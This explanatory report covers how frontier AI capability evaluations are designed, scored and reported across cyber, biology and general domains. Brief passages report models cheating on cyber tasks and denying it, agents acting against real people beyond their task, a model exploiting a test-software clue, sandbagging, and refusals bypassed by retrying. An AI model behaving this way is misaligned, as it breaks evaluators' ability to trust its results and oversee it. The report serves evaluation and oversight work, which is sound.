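# Domain-specific and general capability evaluations of frontier AI models: design and reporting

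## What capability evaluations measure and who reports them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems of their day, run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. Some tests measure broad ability in mathematics, science, programming or office work. Others measure ability in areas where a capable model could help someone do serious harm, such as cyberattacks or making biological weapons. The full set of tests an evaluator runs on a model is called a suite, and it often includes both kinds.

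General results help a buyer choose a model or a researcher follow the pace of progress. Results in a dangerous area can also commit a developer to act. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, describes practice among the large developers who belong to that industry body. These companies set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, and then test for them.

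### Who tests and who publishes

Developers report on their own models, mainly in system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its evaluations and safeguards. Some also write risk reports, which use the results to argue how dangerous the model is. For example, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra covers monitoring, resistance to misuse and an alignment check that came before the company used the model internally.

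In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the government. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release. By then it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the reports it published in mid-2026 carry the old name. Its mandate covers both risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons and the state of international competition in AI, which helps explain why its reports present general and dangerous capabilities together. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing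 its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models both before and after release. It runs separate research on cyber misuse, safeguards and alignment (how reliably systems behave as intended). AISI does not endorse any model as safe, says its tests are not "government safety certificates", and withholds some results because they contain sensitive material.

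Two independent groups are best known for summarising benchmark results in a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs benchmarks itself, gathers results from elsewhere and combines them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, publishes an index that also combines several benchmarks.

Outside checks on individual scores are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results on 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, either the developer or an outsider. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

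### Benchmarks, tasks and scores

A benchmark is a standardised test made up of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's attempts at them. It lets evaluators compare models with one another and over time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much tasks and scoring rules vary within one suite. GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it.

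| Benchmark | One task | What the score counts | GLM-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | A multiple-choice science question at graduate level | Questions answered correctly | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a command-line program in another programming language | Hidden checks that the new program passes | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive | A security puzzle with a definite solution | Puzzles solved | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
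| ExploitBench | A known flaw in a browser component | Markers of progress reached, out of 16 kinds | 21.4 ± 0.9 |

These percentages are not on a common scale, so the ratio between two scores doesn't measure relative ability. GLM-5.2 scores four times as high on science as on exploiting software flaws because the science questions are easier for current models. Scoring rules also differ, since ExploitBench gives partial credit and CTF-Archive does not. Statistical methods such as item response theory are designed to put such results on one scale.

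A benchmark's name may not identify which test was run. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, to Artificial Analysis, which reported the model's accuracy on one part of a 500-problem version. Another evaluator could report a different figure for "MATH" and be equally correct.

The number after the ± sign is the standard error, which estimates how much the score might vary if the evaluator drew a different set of similar tasks. When each task is scored pass or fail, the usual formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. GLM-5.2 passed 39.3% of CTF-Archive's 285 tasks, so the formula gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, as in the table. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, here from roughly 34% to 45%.

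Error bars on a chart may show either standard errors or confidence intervals, so the reader has to check the caption. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the bars on the ExploitBench chart show one standard error. In a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, CAISI drew 95% confidence intervals for the same benchmark. For the same uncertainty, a bar showing a 95% confidence interval is nearly twice as long as one showing one standard error.

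Neither kind accounts for the effect of the evaluator's own choices. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, a drop several times larger than the benchmarks' standard errors of about one point.

### Agent tests and token budgets

Many tests now go beyond question and answer. In an agent test, the model works towards a goal over many steps by running commands, reading the output and deciding what to try next. Software called a scaffold connects the model to its tools. Because an agent could continue almost indefinitely, evaluators set a budget, usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

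For CTF-Archive and PortBench, CAISI set a limit of one million weighted tokens. It counted output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens, including those the agent rereads at each step, at 2%. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens, read one million unique input tokens and processed 18.5 million input tokens in total would exactly reach the limit.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes short and long tests. The short ones, which AISI calls narrow cyber tasks, each examine a specific skill, and the model gets five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. The long ones are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each,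 and its score is the average number of steps it completes.

Such a score depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget together, and it reflects more than one skill. When GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones at around step 11, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security knowledge for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of cyber skill alone is assuming, without evidence, that the model lacked the knowledge.

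### Capability, propensity and safeguards

What a model can do is separate from what it tends to do (its propensity) and from what its safeguards stop. Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules that keep people from using a model for harm.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a capability result on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no weaknesses in it. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

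AISI tested models' propensity to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Propensities can distort capability scores. Taking a shortcut can raise a model's score without demonstrating the skill being tested, while deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, lowers the score and hides the model's ability. Capability tests can also reveal propensities unintentionally. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most evaluation work by October 2026.

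OpenAI also tested the safeguards on the same generation of models using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model is therefore much better at breaking into networks but also much more likely to refuse such requests. Readers would disagree about whether the danger had risen or fallen if some saw only the Zero Energy result and others only the refusal rates.

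### Elicitation and refusals

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance, such as by improving prompts, adding tools, increasing the budget or removing refusals. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching that effort to what a realistic adversary could manage, and leaving a margin for the better techniques that users often find in the months after a release.

Refusals can lower a model's score because scoring rules normally count a refused task as a failure. Suppose a model could solve 60 out of 100 tasks but refuses 20 of those 60. It scores 40 with refusals on and 60 with them off, though its ability is the same. The lower score describes what an ordinary user would get. The higher score describes what someone who had bypassed the safeguards might get, which is why some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing.

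Evaluators can remove some safeguards and leave others in place. System-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests and answers, sit outside the model. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into it. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading American models without system-level safeguards, but it left the trained refusals in place for every model. Its scores are therefore higher than a member of the public would see and possibly lower than a determined attacker could reach.

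For open-weight models, the gap between the two settings is smaller in practice, because anyone with the weights can run the model without filters and can often train it not to refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals just by trying again.

The same benchmark can measure a model's capabilities and test its safeguards if the evaluator changes the setting and the scoring rule. CAISI used ExploitBench to measure how far models could get with system-level safeguards off. It then ran ten of the tasks with the American models' public safeguards on and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused in this test, but it had refused most of the openly malicious requests in a separate one. Its refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on how plainly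 a request states its purpose.

### General suites, subject domains and risk domains

Evaluators group capability tests into general suites and domain suites. A general suite measures a model's overall ability and usually yields one general score. A domain suite covers one field of work or one route to harm and yields a domain score. A model can do better on one than on the other. Epoch AI, which publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber alongside its general index, gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. This model does as well in mathematics as a generally stronger model would be expected to, but its other results are weaker.

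The word "domain" is confusing because it has two meanings. A subject domain is a field of knowledge or work, such as mathematics or software engineering. A risk domain is an area defined by a way of causing serious harm, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. The results table in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment lists cyber, software, science and knowledge, and math under "Domain" without distinguishing the two meanings. Cyber is included because of what an attacker might do with the skill, and the other three are included as branches of general ability.

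Z.ai made claims about GLM-5.2's "coding" ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, if coding includes both software engineering and cyber tasks. But the model's standing differed between software engineering, a subject domain, and cyber, a risk domain. It roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber but scored well below it on CAISI's unpublished software-engineering benchmark.

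The same test can belong to different kinds of domain, depending on the claim the evaluator wants its score to support. CAISI's table lists SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults for a model to repair, under software engineering. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among tests of autonomous capability, as a proxy for a model's potential to act and use tools without supervision.

The biology results are even easier to misread. GPQA Diamond includes biology questions, but CAISI files it under science and knowledge. The assessment's other biology test is a safeguards test, which measures how readily and how fully a model answers sensitive questions, but not whether the answers are right. The assessment therefore does not measure how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

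How far a model appears to be behind the frontier depends on which tests are grouped together. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. It judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but on the long cyber ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months.

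## Choosing the risk domains and placing each test

The grouping of tests can change how capable a model looks, so an evaluator has to decide in advance which risk domains to report separately and which tests count towards each. Large developers mostly agree on the domains. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their assessments typically cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test for deception. Developers disagree much more about where individual tests belong, especially in biology.

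The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes both a benefit and a risk for each. For instance, biological capabilities can lead to cures but can also make weapons easier to create.

### Thresholds and decisions

Separate results matter most where a developer has committed itself to act on them. OpenAI's framework defines two levels, High and Critical, separately for each category, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI applies them. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats, and Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole engineering process without human intervention. In cyber,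 a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

The table's ratings come from that card and from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), except for the GPT-6.2 ratings. Those are as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 card.

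| Model | Card published | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

The cyber rating rose in September and the self-improvement rating in November, while the biology rating stayed the same. A single overall rating would have hidden which domains changed, as well as the only difference between the two GPT-6.2 models.

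These ratings have practical consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. For Astra, it encrypted the saved copies, monitored all internal use of the model with tools, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules.

A rating is still a judgement, and it can go beyond what any one test shows. Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts saw the model compromise a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel without human guidance. The Critical definition refers to "many" such systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate from a few.

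Domain results also matter less once a model is clearly past one threshold and far from the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because it is broadly more capable than earlier models that the company had treated the same way as a precaution. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that the model passes the threshold, but it already applies the matching protections, so a more exact answer would change little.

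### Safeguards, attackers and elicitation

Safeguards also differ by domain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two released forms of the same model. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

For Opus 5, Anthropic made finer distinctions between cyber tasks. Users at every access level can use the model to find flaws in source code, which helps defenders, but the safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs, which is more often offensive. A single cyber score would do little to inform such a decision, because a model can be good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them, as Opus 5 is when compared with Mythos 5.

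Safeguards can weaken in one domain even when the model's ability there has hardly changed. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes no step change in biological capability. But an early version tested without the system-level filters rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark, although GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests in the same setting. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

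The likely attackers also differ between biology and cyber. For biology at the High level, OpenAI is mainly concerned about a novice who needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about one harmful answer and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow the person down. In cyber, it gives priority to jailbreaks that many people could reuse and also considers attacks the model might start on its own. A test of single answers would miss much of both threats.

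Elicitation also differs. Models often refuse questions in biology tests, and the result can depend on how the evaluator counts those refusals. On one 60-question test of laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct answers. OpenAI also reports an upper bound of 90%, or 54 answers, which counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. In its own tests of Astra, SecureBio left refused questions out of the total. That rule would give 38 out of 44 here, or about 86%. OpenAI's indicative threshold for the test is 80%, so Astra is below it on the raw score and above it under either correction.

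For the browser and the operating system, OpenAI's experts focused on time and computing power instead. Astra could run up to 64 subagents, which are copies of itself that work on parts of the task. It first succeeded against the browser after 29 hours, on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed 12 more hours for the official release. An evaluator could state such settings beside each test, so they don't need separate chapters. But these settings make an average of biology and cyber scores very hard to interpret.

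### Withheld results and legal duties

When findings are sensitive, that is a good reason to remove details from a result, but a much weaker reason to leave out the result itself or to keep risk domains apart. OpenAI does not name the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers may not have fixed the flaws. It also keeps its detailed biological threat scenarios private, though it has shown them to selected outside experts. In both areas it still publishes scores or an account of what the model achieved.

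The law also pushes developers towards reporting by risk. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess their most advanced models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They report the results to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

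SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and by its cause. The causes include expert-level help with weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's or user's control.

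Neither text requires a separate score for each domain. A developer could satisfy both with a single document, arranged in almost any order, as long as it covers each risk. The legal argument for assessing risks separately is therefore stronger than the argument for any particular layout.

### Objections to separate reporting

One objection to testing each domain separately is that the same general skill raises scores in all of them. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and it thinks any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to include some general tests that correlate strongly with performance in specialised domains, so that they don't have to test every dangerous area exhaustively. If the correlation were perfect, running the domain tests as well would cost money without adding any information.

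The Forum also warns of exceptions, in which two models score equally on general tests but one has improved in a narrow area that matters for a threat. Even a perfect correlation would not remove the need for domain thresholds, because someone would still have to use domain tests to work out what level of general ability corresponds to dangerous help in each domain.

Results from small domain suites are also noisy. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets (45.5%) in Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test of software similar to the company's own. The standard error is 10.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25% to 66%. This is precise enough to clearly distinguish Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke into one target, but not to reliably distinguish Astra from a model that broke into 13.

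Larger tests can be less precise than they look. SRE-Bench, which tests how well models analyse software without its source code, has 262 programs, but its designers made them from only 19 originals. If a model that can analyse one version can usually analyse the others, the effective sample may be closer to 19. For the same reason, a biology test with 156 questions about 52 laboratory procedures may have an effective sample closer to 52. A general suite can average sampling errors over many more tasks.

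Readers of separate chapters can also miss harms that combine skills. SecureBio gave Astra six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without safeguards reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks require both biology and AI engineering, so a specialist who reads only the biology or AI chapter could underrate this capability, depending on where the developer put the result. The result is also noisy because there were only six tasks.

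These are good reasons to report a general score alongside the domain scores and to include some tests that cross domains, but weak reasons to merge the domains, because a developer could not tell from a merged score which protections to add.

### How developers lay out their reports

Anthropic divides the Opus 5 card into seven areas: evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, cyber, safeguards, agentic safety, alignment, model welfare and capabilities. The chapter on the scaling policy, Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, contains the chemical, biological and AI research tests. Cyber has its own chapter, which covers both what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. General abilities such as coding, mathematics and office work come last.

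This layout scatters some capability evidence. Anthropic tested whether a version of Opus 5 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign by itself, and found it well below the level needed to do so. The result concerns harmful manipulation, one of the EU code's four risks, but it is in the agentic safety chapter, so a reader who looked only at the scaling policy and capabilities chapters would miss it.

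OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers all three tracked categories and their safeguards in one chapter, Preparedness. The nine chapters before it don't cover general ability in coding, mathematics or office work. The company's launch posts do, and they sometimes cover cyber too. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, has sections on professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, so it promotes a skill that the Preparedness chapter treats as a severe risk.

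OpenAI's summaries can also leave out domains. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports the model's Critical rating for cyber but omits its High rating for biology and chemistry. Someone who read only the overview might conclude that the model had reached a threshold only in cyber.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) arranges its tests more usefully. Within each category, it separates the tests that OpenAI used to judge a threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results counted towards the rating and which are background or experiments. This separation also makes it harder for a developer to reclassify a test as informational after an awkward result, at least if the division stays the same from one model to the next.

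Google DeepMind keeps the two kinds of result further apart. In November 2025, it published a report on its Frontier Safety Framework tests of Gemini 3 Pro separately from the model card. Specialists can find the test results in one place, but people who read only the model card see less of the evidence.

General and domain results also often come from different settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement gives scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, while tests for dangerous capability often use versions with fewer safeguards. A correct score can therefore be misleading when moved from one kind of report to the other.

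### From a threat to a set of tests

The Frontier Model Forum describes a process that starts from the threat. Developers choose a broad risk domain, work with experts to write scenarios of how severe harm might come about, and then design tests to fit. A suite designer can turn this into four steps:

1. Describe the attacker, the harm and the main stages between them.
2. List the skills that those stages need, and mark the ones that this attacker lacks and could not easily get elsewhere.
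3. For each marked skill, choose a test whose result would change an expert's estimate of how much the model helps.
4. Ask whether a model could do well on the test through general ability alone. If so, treat the result as background to the domain score and not as part of it.

OpenAI's tests for the High biology threshold follow the first three steps fairly closely. The attacker is a novice who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI thinks one of the main bottlenecks is practical laboratory skill, particularly the tacit knowledge people usually learn by doing the work. It chose four tests of that skill and compared Astra with human experts on each. In the table, the corrected score counts refusals as successes.

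| Test | Questions | Raw score (%) | Corrected score (%) | Threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78 | 63.11 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 41.36 | 45.37 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33 | 90.00 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44 | 63.46 | 36.4 |

Three of the four corrected scores are above their thresholds, so as a precaution OpenAI treats Astra as High. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a lack of laboratory skill is what holds novices back. A model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to guide a clumsy beginner through an experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that studies of people working in real laboratories might change its conclusion. The Forum calls such a study a threat simulation when it covers a large part of the scenario. In one version, some novices attempt a safe stand-in for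 the whole sequence with the model and others attempt it without the model. This avoids assuming which skill is the bottleneck, but it costs far more than a set of questions.

The tests for the Critical level measure the threat less directly. In one, the model predicts how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function. After consulting 14 outside experts, OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.60 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Astra's best score was 0.40. The task is easier than designing something new, because the model receives about half of the measurements before it predicts the rest. A model that fails the task probably couldn't design something new either, but passing doesn't show that it could, so the test is more useful for ruling out a danger than for confirming it.

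A test can also fail the fourth step by accident. OpenAI is retiring a protein-binding test in which the model had to find the one working design among five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some versions of the model figured out that there was only one because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". Finding that clue took general skill at inspecting a computer and no biology. Astra's final score was 0%, so the clue did not raise it, but a higher score would have been hard to trust.

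### Dual-use tests in biology and chemistry

A dual-use test measures a skill that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Many life-science tests are dual-use, and developers put similar ones in different sections of their reports. Anthropic's Opus 5 card lists protein design, organic chemistry and laboratory protocols under general capabilities. The card's risk chapter has other design tests, including one in which the model predicts whether variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly.

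OpenAI treats that virus-shell task as a risk test too, but it also uses protocol questions to judge biological risk. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, lists medicinal chemistry and genomics under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations" and ProtocolQA under "Preparedness Evaluations".

The disagreement over protocols largely disappears once the evaluator specifies the attacker. For a novice, laboratory troubleshooting may be the main obstacle, so protocol tests are directly relevant to CB-1 or OpenAI's High threshold. A well-resourced team already has people who can follow protocols but may lack a world-class designer, so protein design tests are more relevant to CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical threshold. Labelling a test "biology" therefore doesn't settle where it belongs, because the same test can count towards one threshold and be background for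 another in the same domain.

Organic chemistry is harder to place. Most of it has nothing to do with weapons, and a general test would mainly measure ordinary scientific skill. Leaving that test out of the risk chapter makes sense if the chapter has a more specific chemical test. But OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole "biological and chemical" category. Its High rating for Astra is therefore mainly evidence about biology. When a risk category includes chemistry but has no specific chemical test, a general chemistry result may be some of the best evidence available, and the risk chapter should refer to it.

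OpenAI's newest tests go further into ordinary research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two internal, exploratory tests. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI included it because it thinks scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

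That concern is plausible, but the same reasoning would put almost any test of scientific creativity in the risk chapter. Treating such tests as exploratory is a sensible compromise. They can give early warning, and no threshold has to depend on them until experts can explain what score would be dangerous.

A dual-use test needs to appear in only one chapter, the one whose decision it most affects, with a reference to it in the other. An evaluator who moves the test from general capabilities to risk usually has to rerun it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic, for example, leaves safeguards on by default for the evaluations in its Opus 5 card.

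### General skills in cyber and AI research tests

Programming raises the same problem for cyber tests. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a system for scoring the difficulty of simulated cyber operations. Evaluators assign the scores before any model takes part. SOLVE+ covers six capabilities: finding flaws, developing exploits, gathering intelligence, avoiding detection, deceiving people, and planning the operation.

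Irregular left ordinary software engineering off its list of skills, although attackers need it. Other benchmarks already cover it, and the company did not want it to obscure a model's cyber ability, which is harder to measure. Irregular left out malware development for a similar reason, since it draws on software engineering and skills already on the list. But a model could have all of these skills and still fail to combine them, and Irregular agrees that separate malware tests have considerable value before a release.

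For each step of an operation, evaluators score the difficulty of every capability except planning, usually from 0 to 10. They combine the scores with the formula ln(Σeᶜ − (n − 1)), where c is each capability's score and n is the number of scores, so the highest score has the most influence on the result. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets a combined score of 3.2, and a step with two scores of 3.0 gets 3.7. An ordinary average would put the first step below 3.0, wrongly implying that the need to avoid detection makes the step easier.

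Planning is general too, since a model needs it to run a research project or a company's accounts. Irregular kept planning because it turns separate tasks into an operation, but scored it only once for the whole scenario. The evaluator divides the planning score by five and adds the result to the combined score for the steps, so planning normally adds no more than two points. In Irregular's worked example, which imitates the methods of a known espionage group, planning scores 4.2 and contributes 0.84 of the 5.4 total. Readers who think planning doesn't belong in a cyber score can subtract its contribution.

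AI research is even harder to separate from general ability. OpenAI's self-improvement tests include fixing 41 real bugs from its own experiments, writing fast code for its own hardware, and training small models. These software and machine-learning tasks might appear in a general suite, but their link to the threat makes them specific to this domain. The bugs took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve, so a model that fixes them could speed up the company's research directly. The link is weaker for small training runs, which OpenAI says do not demonstrate the ability to run frontier-scale ones.

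General ability is relevant evidence in the AI research domain because an AI researcher needs many different skills. The contents list of Mowshowitz's review places a general index, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, directly after the self-improvement threats. Anthropic includes a section on the trajectory of a similar index among its AI research results for Opus 5. A general score can reasonably inform this domain as long as the developer labels it as general. It would be much weaker evidence about the specific threat in biology or cyber.

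Agentic persistence, the ability to keep working towards a goal over many steps, matters in every domain, whether the task is a long cyberattack, a laboratory project or a research programme. Removing it from domain tests would make them unrealistic, but including it makes failures ambiguous, as AISI found when GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a simulated attack. Evaluators can address this by testing each domain with both short and long tasks. If a model does well on the short tasks and badly on the long ones, poor persistence is a likely cause.

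Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why the short tasks need to cover the same skills as the long ones. The model solved nine of ten long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 59%. On Irregular's short challenges, it averaged 100% in both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but only 52% in avoiding detection. Part of its weakness on long scenarios may therefore be difficulty avoiding detection, though a lack of persistence could also explain the failures. Evaluators could use the step-by-step SOLVE+ scores to check whether the failed attempts stopped at the steps where avoiding detection was hardest.

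## Calculating general and domain scores

After placing each test, an evaluator has to combine the results into general and domain scores. The simplest method is a plain average, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how this can go wrong. The table gives CAISI's results for that model and for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected organisations in April 2026.

| Domain | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) | Difference (points) |
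|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
| Software | PortBench | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Science and knowledge | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| Science and knowledge | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| Maths | OTIS AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
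| Maths | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.0 | −2.8 |

### What a plain average hides

A plain average adds up the scores and divides by the number of tests.

| Tests averaged | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 635.5 ÷ 9 = 70.6 | 760.6 ÷ 9 = 84.5 | 1.2 |
| Two cyber | 60.7 ÷ 2 = 30.4 | 122.8 ÷ 2 = 61.4 | 2.0 |
| Two software | 117.0 ÷ 2 = 58.5 | 169.7 ÷ 2 = 84.9 | 1.5 |
| Two science and knowledge | 165.9 ÷ 2 = 83.0 | 175.9 ÷ 2 = 88.0 | 1.1 |
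| Three maths | 291.9 ÷ 3 = 97.3 | 292.2 ÷ 3 = 97.4 | 1.0 |

The overall scores of 70.6 and 84.5 don't show that Mythos Preview scores twice as high in cyber, or that the two models are level in maths. Three tests (ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and PortBench) account for 80% of the overall difference.

The maths tests make up a third of the average but contribute almost nothing to the difference because they are saturated, with both models scoring near the maximum. Without them, the averages are 57.3 and 78.1, so the gap grows from 13.9 points to 20.8 although neither model has changed. An evaluator could just as easily shrink the original gap to 8.3 points by adding six tests on which both models score 97%.

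The ratios have a different problem, which is that they depend on an arbitrary choice between comparing successes and comparing failures. Mythos Preview's score is 2.0 times GLM-5.2's in cyber and 1.2 times overall, so the gap looks larger in cyber. But GLM-5.2 falls short of full marks by 29.4 points overall and Mythos Preview by 15.5, a ratio of 1.9, while in cyber the shortfalls are 69.7 and 38.6, a ratio of 1.8. By that measure, the gap is slightly smaller in cyber.

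Odds avoid this problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of 3. Measuring failure instead of success inverts the ratio between two models' odds, but the gap it describes stays the same size. If we treat the averages as success rates, Mythos Preview's odds are about 2.3 times GLM-5.2's overall and 3.7 times in cyber.

Plain averages also mislead when a model is missing a test result. In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro has no result for ExploitBench, the hardest test. Its average on the other eight tests is 75.3, which is higher than GLM-5.2's average of 70.6 on all nine. But GLM-5.2 averages 76.8 on the same eight tests, so DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks higher only because its average leaves out ExploitBench.

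### Item response theory and CAISI's scale

Item response theory deals with both the odds and the missing tests. Psychologists developed it for exams in which students may answer different questions. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question, and estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together.

The version CAISI uses has one parameter for each task, its difficulty:

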